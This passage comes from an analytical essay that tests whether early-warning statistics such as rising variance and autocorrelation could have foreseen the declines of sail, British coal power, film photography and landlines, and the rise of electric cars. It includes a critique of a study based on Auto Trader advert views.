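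New ships would be a better measure, but British shipbuilding went through nine major booms and slumps between 1850 and 1914, and a cycle of about seven years produces strong autocorrelation by itself. After the canal opened, orders for sailing ships also tended to rise when orders for steamers fell, so the pattern of fluctuations changed for a reason that had little to do with a general loss of stability.

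The national total would also dilute any warning from a single route. Suppose the ten routes in the example fluctuate independently and equally. If the variance on one route quadruples as it nears its threshold, the variance of the total rises by only 30%, which is less than the standard error of an estimate from twenty annual values. Because the routes switch one after another, one is nearly always close to its threshold, so the total variance might not trend upward.

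Freight rates on a single route would respond much faster than the size of the fleet, but the telegraph spread around the time the Suez Canal opened. In the 1820s, a letter from London took more than three months to reach Bombay. By the early 1870s, a message took hours. Owners could then send ships away from ports that had too many, so freight rates probably recovered faster from local shocks. That would lower autocorrelation just as sail was losing the route, and could cancel out a rise that would have warned of the takeover.

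World energy records are even less suitable, because the figures for wood are partly artificial and the totals combine many countries. Neither Harley nor Marchetti and Nakicenovic tested for rising variance or autocorrelation. Damásio and Mendonça applied time-series statistics to sail and steam, but they tested whether one technology's growth helped to predict the other's, not whether sail was recovering more slowly from shocks.

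## Britain's exit from coal-fired electricity

Britain's grid operators record how much power each fuel supplies in every half-hour, whereas ship registers and world energy statistics are annual at best. Coal-fired electricity therefore offers far more observations than horses or sailing ships do. It also disappeared quickly, falling from 39% of the UK's electricity in 2012 to none after 30 September 2024, when the last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed.

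| Year | Coal's share of generation | Log-odds | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 32% | −0.8 | |
| 2012 | 39% | −0.4 | +0.03 |
| 2014 | 30% | −0.8 | −0.20 |
| 2015 | 22% | −1.3 | −0.42 |
| 2016 | 9% | −2.3 | −1.05 |
| 2017 | 7% | −2.6 | −0.27 |
| 2019 | 2% | −3.9 | −0.65 |
| 2020 | 1.8% | −4.0 | −0.11 |
| 2023 | 1% | −4.6 | −0.20 |
| 2024 | 0.6% | −5.1 | −0.51 |

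*The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (Mayo, 2024) gives the shares for 2012, 2017 and 2019, and Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* gives most of the others. *Rapid fuel switching from coal to natural gas through effective carbon pricing* (Wilson and Staffell, 2018) reports that coal output fell by 70% between 2014 and 2016, which puts the 2014 share at about 30%. The last figure comes from *Britain's Electricity Explained*, by the grid operator, NESO.

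Coal's log-odds were rising slightly before 2012. They then began to fall, at first by 0.20 per year, which was no faster than in the 1990s. Lenton, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, report that coal dropped from 62% of generation in 1991 to 33% in 1997, which is also a fall of 0.20 per year in log-odds. The sharpest break came between 2015 and 2016, when the log-odds fell five times as fast.

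Over 2012 to 2019 as a whole, the log-odds of coal's share fell by about 0.49 per year, equivalent to a takeover time of nine years, compared with 49 years for steam to replace sail in the British fleet. The slopes after 2019 mean little, because rounding a share of 1.4% down to 1% changes the log-odds by 0.34, and Ratcliffe ran for only nine months in 2024.

### What pushed coal out

Old age and air-pollution rules weakened coal first. The last new coal units in Britain opened in 1986, and E.ON cancelled its plan for another plant at Kingsnorth in Kent in 2010. From 2008, an EU directive limited air pollution from large power plants. According to Carbon Brief, many owners avoided the cost of pollution controls by agreeing to run their plants for a limited number of hours and no later than 2015. Half of Britain's coal capacity closed in the five years to 2017.

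In April 2013, the government began charging power stations for their carbon dioxide, on top of the price they already paid in the EU's carbon market. It wanted to keep the combined price above a floor that would rise to about £70 a tonne by 2030. Sharpe and Lenton (2021), in *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals*, put the extra charge at £9 a tonne from 2013 and £18 from April 2015. Leroutier (2021) gives a lower starting rate of €5.9, or about £5. The government later froze the charge at £18 until at least 2021 instead of raising it as planned.

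Gas became cheaper relative to coal in the same years. Wilson and Staffell calculate that a carbon price of £50 a tonne would have made gas the cheaper fuel in 2013, but by 2016 a price of £16 was enough.

Wind and solar power grew from 6% of generation in 2012 to 34% in 2023. Their annual output rose by 75 terawatt-hours (TWh), a little over half of what coal lost, while electricity demand fell by 16%. In the sharp break between 2015 and 2016, coal output fell by 46 TWh and gas output rose by 43 TWh. Output from renewables changed by less than 1 TWh, so wind and solar did not cause the break. By 2023 gas output was back near its 2012 level, so comparing 2012 with 2023 hides its temporary rise in 2016, which equalled about 30% of coal's total fall.

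In 2015 the government announced that coal power would end by 2025, and in 2021 it brought the date forward to October 2024. Coal's share of electricity was already down to 22% in 2015 and about 2% in 2021, so these announcements can't have started the decline. They gave owners a reason not to spend money keeping old plants open.

### How a small charge reverses the running order

Power companies run the plants with the lowest running costs first and add more expensive ones as demand rises, a sequence engineers call the merit order. A carbon charge affects this order because coal emits more carbon dioxide than gas per unit of electricity. The UK government's *Fuel mix disclosure data table* (2025) gives 0.919 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh) for coal and 0.382 for gas, so each extra £1 charged per tonne of carbon dioxide raises the cost of coal power by 54p per MWh more than that of gas power.

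Suppose the fuel for one MWh costs £20 in a coal plant and £29 in a gas plant. The EU carbon price is £4 a tonne, roughly its level in 2016, and the British charge adds £18.

| Running cost per MWh | Coal plant | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel only | £20.00 | £29.00 |
| With the EU price of £4 | £23.70 | £30.50 |
| With the British charge as well, £22 in total | £40.20 | £37.40 |

Gas ends up only £2.80 cheaper, but that is enough to put it ahead of coal. Real plants differ in efficiency, so they would switch order over a range of carbon prices. The charge alone could not have put gas ahead. A switching price of £50 per tonne in 2013 implies that coal was then about £27 per MWh cheaper before any carbon cost, so even the full £22 per tonne would have left coal £15 per MWh cheaper.

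Under the new order, a coal plant loses most of its running hours. Suppose there are 10 gigawatts (GW) of coal plants and 20 GW of gas plants. The demand left after nuclear, wind and solar exceeds 10 GW for 7,000 hours a year and 20 GW for 2,000.

If coal runs first, a coal plant runs at full output for those 7,000 hours. Some gas plants must run too, so their cost sets the market price. Coal then earns about £6.80 per MWh above its fuel and carbon costs, or about £48 million a year for a 1 GW plant. If staff, maintenance and other fixed costs come to £40 million, the plant makes a small profit.

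If gas runs first, the coal plant runs only in the 2,000 hours when demand exceeds 20 GW, and it must earn £20 per MWh above its running costs to cover its fixed costs. Prices jump on cold evenings, but if the plant averages only £5 per MWh above running costs, it loses £30 million a year and its owner will probably close it. Peter Atherton, a utility analyst whom Sharpe and Lenton quote, said in April 2016 that the higher carbon tax had "flipped the economics over from barely profitable to loss-making".

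The switch also requires spare gas plants. If the country had only 10 GW of them, it would still need coal for 7,000 hours a year, whatever the charge.

### Did the market tip?

Sharpe and Lenton argue that British coal passed two tipping points, one in the order in which power plants run and one in the profitability of coal plants. From late 2015 to 2018, Britain's carbon price was high enough to make gas cheaper than coal, whereas across the EU this happened for only a few months in 2017. A small change in relative prices eliminated a large part of the hours that coal plants ran. They accept that a higher gas price could have reversed this. But the lost hours also made plants unprofitable, and owners could not easily go back after closing and demolishing them. Lenton and colleagues also count British coal among the tipping points that countries have passed.

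Wilson and Staffell describe the same events as fuel switching. They argue that Britain could switch so fast because it already had underused gas plants and enough pipelines to supply them, its politicians were willing to penalise coal, and the two fuels were close enough in price. On this reading, the market could respond to strong policy at once, without the switch having to spread or reach a critical mass, and Britain could have gone back to coal for as long as the coal plants were standing.

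Germany also had underused gas plants but no extra carbon charge, and its output from coal and lignite (a soft brown coal) fell by only 5% between 2014 and 2016, against 70% in Britain. The comparison is rough because Germany was closing its nuclear plants and had lignite mines of its own to protect.

Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, made a more careful estimate by combining several European countries into an artificial Britain without the carbon charge. In an average year between 2013 and 2017, the charge reduced emissions from British power stations by 20% to 26%. Part of the reduction came from plants already at risk from air-pollution rules, which the charge made more likely to close. This is good evidence that the policy mattered, but a market without a threshold could have responded just as strongly.

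The running order lacks the self-reinforcing feedback that a tipping point needs. Prices determine which order is cheapest, regardless of whether coal had 40% or 10% of the market last year. The record before 2012 fits this well. Gas halved coal's share in the 1990s, but coal then stayed at around a third of generation for more than a decade, and its output rose and fell as the gas price changed. If the switch to gas in the 1990s had been a tipping point, coal's share should have kept falling.

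The plant closures are a better candidate for a tipping point. Britain's carbon charge did not rise after 2015, yet coal's share fell from 9% in 2016 to 2% in 2019. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 sent gas prices soaring, ending the cheap gas that had helped displace coal, but Mayo notes that the trend away from coal did not reverse. A tipping point should produce this kind of persistence.

But other pressures on coal had grown in the meantime, including tighter pollution limits from 2016 and more wind power. By 2022, few coal plants remained, and the law required them to close within two years. Demolishing a plant can make its closure permanent without causing others to close. Each closure may even delay the next, because power becomes scarcer on cold evenings and the remaining coal plants earn higher prices. Most likely, policy and cheaper gas together pushed relative prices past a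 threshold, and the closures then made the result hard to undo.

### What a sudden policy change does to the statistics

Lenton and colleagues wrote in 2025 that initial tests of early opportunity signals had been limited to the car market, so it appears that nobody had published such a test for British coal by then. The half-hourly records contain 17,520 values a year, far more than any test needs, but testing is difficult because the main change came in a step.

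Suppose coal's old position was a stable state with a threshold, and its recovery rate followed Wissel's square-root law. Halfway to the threshold, lag-1 autocorrelation would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.61, and variance by 20%. If a tax rise covers the other half overnight, the market skips the stretch where most of the warning would appear. An analyst would have to detect the small early rise, and reliably detecting an increase in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 860 observations in each of two windows.

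Britain's carbon charge reached £18 a tonne in April 2015, and gas became cheaper than coal late that year. The period between the two events contains about eight monthly output figures, or about 240 daily ones. Daily output mainly shows how the grid recovers from a broken generator or a cold spell, which takes days or weeks. Owners decide over months or years whether to keep a plant, so daily figures add little information about whether their commitment to coal was weakening.

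Variance, by contrast, can rise when no stable state is weakening. When coal and gas cost nearly the same, ordinary price movements can change which runs first from one day to the next. If coal is £9 cheaper on average and the gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of £2, the order almost never changes. If coal is only £1 cheaper, gas runs first on about three days in ten. Coal's output then swings widely, and its autocorrelation largely reflects how long gas price movements last.

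Later, coal became a backup fuel, which also changed its fluctuations. A chart of daily output in the BBC's *UK to finish with coal power after 142 years* shows coal supplying 40% or 50% of the electricity on many days in the early 2010s. The first day without any coal power came in 2017. Suppose the coal fleet either produces 8 GW or stands idle on a given day. If it runs on nine days in ten, the variance of its output is 64 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 5.8. If it runs on half of all days, the variance is 16, almost three times as large, and if it runs on one day in ten, the variance is back at 5.8. This rise and fall results from how often the fleet runs, but it would look like a warning followed by a transition.

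A fair test would therefore have to predict coal's output from demand, temperature, wind, sunshine, and the prices of coal, gas and carbon, and then compute the statistics on what the prediction leaves unexplained. It would also have to allow for the time of day, the day of the week, the season and the number of available plants, since owners with a limited allowance of running hours chose when to use it, and Drax, the largest plant, converted four of its six units to burn wood. Running the same procedure on data from Germany, where no comparable switch followed, would show how easily it gives a false alarm.

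Sharpe and Lenton suggest looking for slowing down in coal firms' share prices instead. Share prices respond to news about the future, so they could show a loss of confidence before any plant closes. But if traders have removed the predictable patterns, a share price stays at its current level until more news arrives, so its lag-1 autocorrelation is already close to 1 and has almost no room to rise. Several owners of British coal plants, such as SSE, RWE and EDF, also ran many other kinds of power station, so their share prices would be a poor measure of confidence in coal.

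Public fuel and carbon prices were better evidence about the order in which power plants would run than fluctuations were. Anyone who compared those prices in 2014 could have calculated how much further the gas price had to fall, or the carbon price had to rise, before gas plants ran ahead of coal plants.

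## The collapse of film photography and the decline of the landline

The US government did not use a tax or a deadline to phase out photographic film or landline telephones, so neither case has the sudden policy change that complicates the history of British coal. American film sales and the number of American phone lines both peaked around 2000. By 2010, film had almost disappeared from everyday use, but about 70% of American adults still had a landline at home.

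### Film's fall after 2000

*How much longer can photographic film hold on?* (2011) gives sales figures from the Photo Marketing Association, an American trade body.

| American sales | 2000 | Later | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of film | 786 million | 20 million (2011, forecast) | 28% |
| Single-use film cameras | 162 million | 31 million (2011, forecast) | 14% |
| Reusable film cameras | 19.7 million | 280,000 (2009) | 38% |

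Sales of reusable cameras fell fastest because people could stop buying them and keep using the ones they had. Film sales are a better measure of use, since each roll can be used only once. Counting each single-use camera as one roll, Americans bought 948 million rolls in 2000 and about 51 million in 2011, an average fall of 23% a year.

Fujifilm's *Highly functional materials* and Shutterbug's *Industry Perspective* both put the decline at about 20% a year. PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018) describes a world market that shrank very slowly at first and then by 20% or 30% a year. The sources agree less about when the decline began. Fujifilm dates the peak to 2000 and PetaPixel to 2001, but a Fujifilm executive told Gampat, a photography journalist, that the world market peaked in 2002 and the American one in 2003. An analyst who ended the data series at the peak could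 be off by three years, a large error for a market that changed completely in a decade.

Digital cameras took over even faster. In 2000, members of the camera makers' trade body, CIPA, shipped roughly 10 million digital cameras and 32 million film cameras worldwide. Shipments of the two were about equal in 2002, and in 2005 members shipped roughly 65 million digital cameras and 5 million film cameras. The log-odds of digital's share rose by about 0.74 per year, which gives a takeover time of six years.

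Little kept film users from switching to digital. They didn't have to wait for friends to switch, and they could keep their old prints. Suppose a roll and its prints cost £8 and a digital camera costs £200. A keen photographer who uses 20 rolls a year recovers the price of the camera in 15 months, but a family that uses three rolls a year needs more than eight years. If the camera's price falls to £50, the family needs only about two years. This looks like a smooth takeover, in which different users switch at different times as the price falls.

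The log-odds did rise about one and a half times as fast after 2002 as before, but a fixed critical mass of 5% would have more than doubled the slope. Digital cameras were also getting cheaper and better, which could explain the increase without any critical mass.

Digital cameras then declined too. According to Statista's *Market share of leading digital camera manufacturers worldwide as of December 2023*, shipments peaked at over 121 million in 2010 and fell to nearly 8 million in 2021, an average drop of 22% a year, almost the same as film's. PetaPixel's *The Rise and Crash of the Camera Industry in One Chart* (2024) attributes this collapse to smartphones.

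### Two decades of giving up the landline

The US National Health Interview Survey has asked since 2003 whether people have a working landline at home. *Wireless Substitution* (Blumberg and Luke, 2024) reports that 76.0% of adults lived in mobile-only homes (at least one mobile phone and no landline) in late 2023. Only one adult in 28 did in late 2003, according to the CDC's *Wireless Substitution*. The 2018 figure comes from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Wireless Substitution* (2019), and the rest come from earlier reports by Blumberg and Luke.

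| Half-year | Adults in mobile-only homes | Log-odds | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 | 3.6% | −3.3 | |
| Late 2006 | 11.8% | −2.0 | +0.43 |
| Late 2010 | 27.8% | −1.0 | +0.26 |
| Early 2014 | 43.1% | −0.3 | +0.19 |
| Late 2018 | 56.7% | 0.3 | +0.12 |
| Late 2023 | 76.0% | 1.2 | +0.18 |

The share passed 10% in 2006. If it keeps growing as fast as it has since 2018, it will reach 90% around 2030, which would make the takeover time about 24 years.

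The slope fell for fifteen years, whereas a fixed critical mass would have made it rise. The slowdown is also visible in the raw shares. On a Fisher–Pry curve, the share grows fastest near 50%, but eWeek's *Landlines Left Behind as American Households Go Wireless* reported that the share of mobile-only households grew only 1.8 percentage points in the first half of 2012, the smallest six-month increase since the start of 2008.

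The people who found it easiest to give up a landline probably did so first. In early 2007, 28% of adults in rented homes had only mobile phones, compared with 7% of those in owner-occupied homes. Moving makes it easier to give up a landline, because people can choose not to order a new one instead of having to cancel. Age made an even bigger difference. More than half of adults aged 25 to 29 were mobile-only by late 2010, a level that people aged 65 and over reached about thirteen years later. The national figure therefore combines several takeovers that started at different times, as the shipping totals did.

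Most people bought a mobile phone, kept their landline, and gradually stopped using it. In late 2023, 75% of adults had a mobile of their own and no landline at home, and another 14% had both but took all or almost all of their calls on the mobile. Together these groups made up 89% of adults, so mobile phones had taken over more of the calls than the number of remaining landlines suggests.

People kept landlines because they worked where mobile reception was poor, could connect a burglar alarm, and were often sold in a package with internet access. These packages mattered a great deal in Britain, where most home broadband required people to rent a phone line. Verdict's *Have mobile phones replaced landlines?* cites figures from the regulator, Ofcom, showing that only 18% of UK households were mobile-only at the start of 2017. In the United States, the share was 52.5% in the first half of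 that year. British users saved less by cancelling, so conditions in the two rich countries differed, and the gap does not by itself show two stable states.

### Why a firm can fail while its market shrinks smoothly

Suppose a company sells 100 million rolls of film a year at £3 each. Materials and delivery cost £1 a roll, which leaves £2 towards factories, staff and debt payments. These fixed costs come to £160 million a year however much film the company sells. If sales fall by 20% a year and the company cannot cut these costs, the results are as follows.

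| Year | Rolls sold | Income after materials and delivery | Fixed costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | £200 million | £160 million | £40 million |
| 1 | 80 million | £160 million | £160 million | £0 |
| 2 | 64 million | £128 million | £160 million | −£32 million |
| 3 | 51 million | £102 million | £160 million | −£58 million |

A 20% fall in sales wipes out the profit. The company may go bankrupt in year 2 or 3, when its lenders lose patience, even though its customers are leaving at a steady rate. Someone who watched only the company would see a sudden collapse, but no threshold in how people choose cameras would have caused it.

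One company's failure can even help the others. If five equal companies share a market that shrinks by 20% and one of them closes, the remaining four can take over its customers and return to their old sales. This is a damping feedback, like the higher prices that remaining coal plants could receive after others closed.

The big film makers failed or left the business at different times, although they all faced the same decline. AgfaPhoto became insolvent in 2005, and Konica Minolta announced in 2006 that it would leave photography. Kodak stopped selling reusable film cameras in the United States in 2004 and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012, when American film sales had fallen by about 95%. Fujifilm survived by moving into other products.

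Kodak's bankruptcy had causes besides falling film sales. TechRadar's *Fujifilm* notes that Kodak still described its film division as profitable when it filed. Kodak had closed film factories as demand fell, but it still owed pensions and health benefits to former employees, and it had spent heavily on newer businesses such as printers. It left bankruptcy in 2013 and went on making film.

The biggest American landline companies avoided this kind of crisis because they also owned mobile networks. Fortune (2017) reports that AT&T and Verizon lost landline revenue while their wireless revenue boomed. Frontier Communications, which sold landlines and wired internet access but had no mobile network, filed for bankruptcy in April 2020 with large debts. Its failure left no clear mark on the national series. The National Center for Health Statistics put the share of adults in mobile-only homes at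 65.8% in late 2020, so the log-odds rose by 0.19 a year over the two years before and 0.17 a year over the three years after. (The pandemic changed how the survey collected its data in 2020, so the two slopes are only roughly comparable.)

### When the photo lab closes

A firm's customers may have no reason to leave together, but they often share equipment that costs more per person when fewer people use it, and this could create a real tipping point. R&D World describes a photo lab that once developed 300 rolls on a good day and was down to 8 or 10. If such a lab costs £300 a day to run, the cost per roll rises from £1 to at least £30. The lab may then raise its prices or close, which leads more people to give up film, so other labs lose customers too.

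Film users could still post their rolls to labs that served the whole country, which limited this feedback. The Fujifilm executive Gampat interviewed said the film market seemed to level off in 2013, and Fujifilm later estimated American sales at 18 million rolls a year. If losing local labs had pushed film below critical mass, sales should have kept falling towards zero.

Telephone lines have the same problem with fixed costs. If the cables serving 100 homes cost £12,000 a year to maintain, each home must pay £10 a month. With 50 subscribers, each must pay £20, and with 25, £40. But internet customers can pay for part of the same network, and regulators have often limited what companies charge for a basic line.

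If losing subscribers had raised costs and driven more subscribers away, the log-odds of not having a landline should have risen faster as landlines became rarer. Instead, the rise slowed until 2018. It has sped up modestly since then, which fits this feedback but also fits older people getting used to mobile phones. A landline can still call any mobile, so people who keep one can still reach those who give theirs up.

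### What people could see beforehand

Total film sales gave little warning, because they reached a record in 2000. Sales of ordinary rolls fell that year to 786 million, from more than 800 million in 1999, but Americans bought enough single-use cameras to make up the difference. Even without them, a drop of about 2% would not have looked alarming.

Kodak's profits gave no better warning. The company earned about $1.4 billion in 2000 and less than $0.1 billion in 2001, though revenue fell only about 5%. A recession and the one-off cost of cutting jobs caused part of that drop, but it shows that a healthy profit can almost disappear within a year.

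Kodak's share price moved earlier, falling from above $90 in early 1997 to below $40 by the end of 2000. Someone who sold the shares in 1998 because of digital cameras would have been right, but the fall had other causes. Fujifilm was fighting a price war with Kodak in the 1990s and taking some of its customers, which would have hurt Kodak even without digital cameras.

Some managers saw the change coming long before investors did, but their timing would have been a poor guide to when the market would turn. In 1981, Vincent Barabba, who ran Kodak's market research, led a study which concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. American film sales kept growing for almost twenty years. In early 2012, late in the decline, a Fujifilm manager told TechRadar that sales had fallen less than the company had forecast.

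Other signs of a weakening incumbent, such as a loss of political support, can appear before sales fall. For film and landlines, comparisons of cost and convenience probably gave better warning than any pattern in the fluctuations. Anyone could work out how many rolls of film a digital camera had to replace before it paid for itself, and repeat the calculation each year as prices fell.

### Whether the statistics could have worked

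As with British coal, it appears that nobody had published a test of variance or autocorrelation on film or landlines by 2025.

Film is one of the better candidates for testing early-warning statistics because people buy it often and use it up, so its sales can respond to a shock within months. Extending digital's growth backwards at 0.74 a year puts its share of camera shipments at 1% in about 1995 or 1996, so the series should end there. PetaPixel's chart of camera shipments begins in 1951, which gives about 45 annual values before that cutoff, too few to detect even a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9.

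Monthly film sales from 1980 to 1995 would provide 192 values, enough to detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 but only half the number needed to detect a rise to 0.7. The analyst would have to remove the Christmas and summer holiday peaks and check whether price wars between Kodak and Fujifilm had made sales more variable. Sales to the public would be better than factory shipments, because shops build up stocks and run them down. Even with ideal data, finding no rise would not count as a missed warning if film declined because digital cameras became cheaper.

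The telephone survey can't support the test because it has no observations from the stable period. The takeover had already begun when the survey's landline questions began in early 2003, with about 3% of adults living in mobile-only homes. Blumberg and Luke also warn that the questionnaire changed in 2007 and the sample design in 2016.

Survey error also hides the fluctuations. The five half-yearly figures from late 2021 to late 2023 all lie within half a percentage point of a straight line, and each has a standard error of about half a point. Random sampling alone would produce departures that large, so any real fluctuations are too small to measure with these data. A usable series would have to come from the phone companies, as monthly counts of cancelled lines from the 1990s. Those counts would need separate figures for second lines, which many households had ordered for dial-up internet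 and dropped when they got broadband.

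## Electric cars: the direct tests of the statistics

Unlike in the earlier cases, researchers have computed variance and autocorrelation directly for the takeover by electric cars. One test used the adverts that British car buyers looked at online, and another used the market shares of conventional cars in five countries. The records ended while the takeover was still at an early stage, so later sales, which the researchers could not have known, provide a check on their results. The two tests are not fully independent, because Boulton, Buxton and Lenton worked on both the advert study and the later version of the market-share study.

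### Five shocks to British car shoppers

Boulton and colleagues obtained daily records from Auto Trader, the largest British website for buying and selling cars, from the start of 2018 to July 2023. The records included each advert's price and how many people viewed it each day. About 94% of the adverts were for second-hand cars. The researchers calculated the share of all views that went to fully electric cars, which was small but growing.

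Advert views meet several of the requirements for a fair test. The data contain about 2,000 daily values, and people can react to news within hours because looking at an advert is free. That also makes a view a much weaker sign of commitment than a purchase.

The share jumped at least three standard deviations above its trend on five occasions.

| Date | Shock | Shocks in the two years up to this date, including this one |
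|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2020 | Government announces a ban on new petrol cars from 2035 | 1 |
| 18 November 2020 | Government brings the ban forward to 2030 | 2 |
| 29 September 2021 | Fear of a lorry-driver shortage leads to panic buying of petrol | 3 |
| 10 March 2022 | Fuel prices jump after Russia invades Ukraine | 3 |
| 8 June 2022 | Fuel prices jump again | 4 |

Boulton and colleagues measured the return time after each shock, meaning the number of days until the share had fallen 75% of the way back to its earlier level. If a shock lifted the share from 1% to 2%, the return time would end when the share fell to 1.25%. From the second shock onwards, each return took longer than the one before. The return in June 2022 took more than six times as long as the one in November 2020. The researchers interpret this as petrol and diesel cars losing their hold on buyers' attention.

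The paper does not claim that this trend is statistically significant. If the order were random, four return times would rise steadily one time in 24, or about 4%. But the run starts at the second shock, and the chance is 7.5% if a rising run of four at either end of the record would have counted.

The shape of the recoveries is also a problem for the theory. Near a stable state, a disturbance should fade exponentially, and the researchers first planned to estimate the recovery rate λ by fitting an exponential curve. The curve fitted poorly, especially for the early shocks, because interest dropped very quickly at first. They chose return time instead because it does not depend on the shape of the curve, but for the same reason it is only loosely related to λ.

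### Autocorrelation, variance and price bands

Boulton and colleagues then removed the trend from the whole series and computed both statistics in a two-year moving window. Lag-1 autocorrelation rose with a Kendall's τ of 0.758 (p = 0.016), and variance rose with a τ of 0.885 (p < 0.001). Both also rose with other window lengths and amounts of smoothing.

The rise in variance is easy to explain without a tipping point, because the researchers analysed the raw share, whose fluctuations tend to grow as the share does. That growth alone doesn't change autocorrelation, so the autocorrelation result is stronger evidence.

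They also divided the adverts into price bands of £5,000, because cheaper electric cars should match the price of petrol cars sooner. In the bands from £10,000 to £20,000, electric cars' share of views seemed to take off in December 2022. The researchers ended each of these series where a program that searches for unusually steep stretches placed the change, and both statistics had risen beforehand, with τ between 0.51 and 0.73. (They did not cut the series for the whole market in this way, so it includes seven months in which, on their own account, part of the market may already have tipped.)

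Most of the trends across the price bands were not significant, particularly for autocorrelation. Autocorrelation rose most strongly in the £55,000 to £60,000 band, where price parity should have come late. With 26 bands, chance alone would produce about one significant result for each statistic.

Falling prices could also have produced the takeoff in the cheaper bands. From March 2023, many electric cars that drivers had leased in 2020 came up for resale, and the extra supply pushed prices down. A car whose price drops from £22,000 to £18,000 moves into a cheaper band. That band then contains more electric cars, so their share of views rises even if buyers are no keener on them. The paper describes the extra supply as a plausible cause of the upturn, though the first signs of the takeoff came three months before the resales began.

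### The reviewers' objections

The journal published the reviews by Lennart Baumgärtner and Gianluca Grimalda alongside the paper. Both reviewers liked the idea and the data but doubted how much the results could show.

Baumgärtner complained that the first version did not define a tipping point. New technologies often spread along S-curves over several decades, so he could not tell what tipping would mean here. In reply, Boulton and colleagues added the definition based on a critical mass of adopters. The argument still has a gap, because one large push can take a market past a critical mass without the slow loss of stability that the statistics measure.

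Grimalda questioned whether the market had two stable states. He argued that supply and demand could balance at any share of electric cars, from none to all, unless some feedback made the shares in between unstable. The researchers answered that several such feedbacks exist. More electric cars make it worth building more chargers, which makes the next electric car more useful, and larger factories make batteries cheaper. The researchers also cited the car's replacement of the horse, but the American record shows little sign of a threshold there. Lenton and colleagues describe similar feedbacks for British electric cars, along with opposing ones such as lobbying by firms that would lose from the change. The reinforcing feedbacks make a threshold possible, but they may not be strong enough to create one.

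Grimalda also wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch based on four slow recoveries. The researchers agreed that they had not firmly established the draft's claim that some price ranges had crossed a tipping point. In the published abstract, they write that some may have, but they still begin the discussion by reporting evidence that a tipping point has occurred in some price ranges.

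He also asked whether the choice of shocks was biased, since other rises in fuel prices might have had no effect on views. The researchers confirmed that some rises had no effect, and suggested that the one in June 2022 drew attention because petrol was approaching £2 a litre. Their replies set the cutoff for a shock at two standard deviations above the trend, but the final paper uses three.

The most technical dispute was about the p-values. The researchers shuffled the detrended data into random order 10,000 times and recomputed the statistics each time to see what trends could arise by chance. Baumgärtner objected that shuffling discards the autocorrelation that real data have even when nothing is changing. The researchers replied that the test is meant to remove that autocorrelation.

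Baumgärtner was right to worry, mainly because of the spikes. A real spike lasts for days and raises the autocorrelation of every window that contains it. Shuffling scatters those days over five and a half years, so the artificial series have hardly any lasting spikes. The p-value therefore cannot distinguish a loss of stability from a few lasting spikes that happened to come late in the record. A better comparison would keep each spike whole and move it to a random date.

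### Fewer than three separate windows

The paper gives the sample size for both trends as 1,286, which is the number of windows. Each window covers two years and shares all but one of its days with the next. The whole record is five and a half years long, so it fits fewer than three windows that don't overlap.

The dates of the shocks make this worse. The first window ends in December 2019 and contains no shocks, a window ending in the summer of 2022 contains four, and the last window contains three. If each shock adds a spike of similar size and length, variance and autocorrelation will tend to rise over the record simply because the later windows contain more shocks.

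Boulton and colleagues know that the spikes influence the statistics, and report that significant rises remain after they filter out the spikes. This is their best defence, but the paper is unclear about how the filtering worked. They write in the results that wider smoothing removes the spikes better, but in the discussion that narrower smoothing does. Narrow smoothing follows a spike more closely, but it also removes some of the slow recoveries that the test is meant to detect. Auto Trader owns the data and has not made them public, so other researchers cannot easily settle the matter.

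### When the shock itself lasts longer

Return time measures how fast a market recovers only if the shock has ended. Suppose interest in electric cars always fades by half in two days. After a news story that lasts one day, interest is 75% of the way back four days later. If petrol instead stays expensive for three weeks, interest stays high throughout and then takes the same four days to fade. The return takes 25 days, more than six times as long, even though the market recovers just as fast.

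The five shocks changed in this way. The first two were announcements about a ban many years ahead, and the last three affected how easily people could fill their tanks that week. After the June 2022 shock, petrol prices kept rising until early July. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own spike controls for differences between the events, but this corrects for a shock's size, not its length. They already plot weekly petrol prices beside the views, so they could check the result by first removing the part of the view share that fuel prices explain.

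Global Tipping Points (2023) has the same difficulty with car sales after the 2008 financial crisis. Sales recovered faster in Denmark than in the United States, and did not recover in Greece. The report interprets this as a difference in resilience, though it accepts that the crisis hit each economy differently. Greece was in recession for years, so its car market may have been responding normally to a shock that had not ended.

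The fuel shock of 2026 shows how a long shock can be mistaken for a market that has almost stopped recovering. Enquiries about electric cars on Auto Trader jumped after war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February, according to Car Dealer Magazine's *Electric car enquiries jump as fuel price concerns drive interest*. In November, fuel costs were still driving interest and raising used electric car prices, as Robinson reported in *Used electric car prices bounce by up to 28%*. Anyone timing the market's return to normal from February would still have been waiting more than eight months later, because petrol was still expensive.

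### Did used electric cars take off?

The paper suggested that a tipping point in sales might follow the one in interest. Electric cars made up 2.5% of British used-car sales in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025 (Car Dealer Magazine, *Used car market records third consecutive year of growth*, 2026), then 4.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (City AM, *Used EV sales soar as drivers look to curb fuel costs*, 2026). Petrol and diesel cars still made up 88% of sales. The log-odds of the electric share rose by 0.35 between 2024 and 2025, which would mean a takeover time of about 13 years if that rate continued.

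Growth has slowed as the share has risen. The number of used electric cars sold grew by 46% in 2025 and by 32% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. *EVs lead the charge as used car market grows* (Allan, 2026) puts growth at 24%, the latest figure available by November. Growth should speed up once sales pass a fixed critical mass. Supply may explain the slowdown, because electric cars' share of new sales levelled off in 2023, and cars leased that year reached the used market in 2026.

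National totals can hide a faster change among newer cars. Car Dealer Magazine reported that electric cars made up a record 19.5% of Auto Trader's enquiries about cars up to five years old in March 2026. But in the same article, an Auto Trader executive said that earlier peaks in interest, including one in 2022, had not led to lasting increases in purchases. Two of the five shocks came in 2022, and their recoveries were among the slowest.

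### Five national car markets

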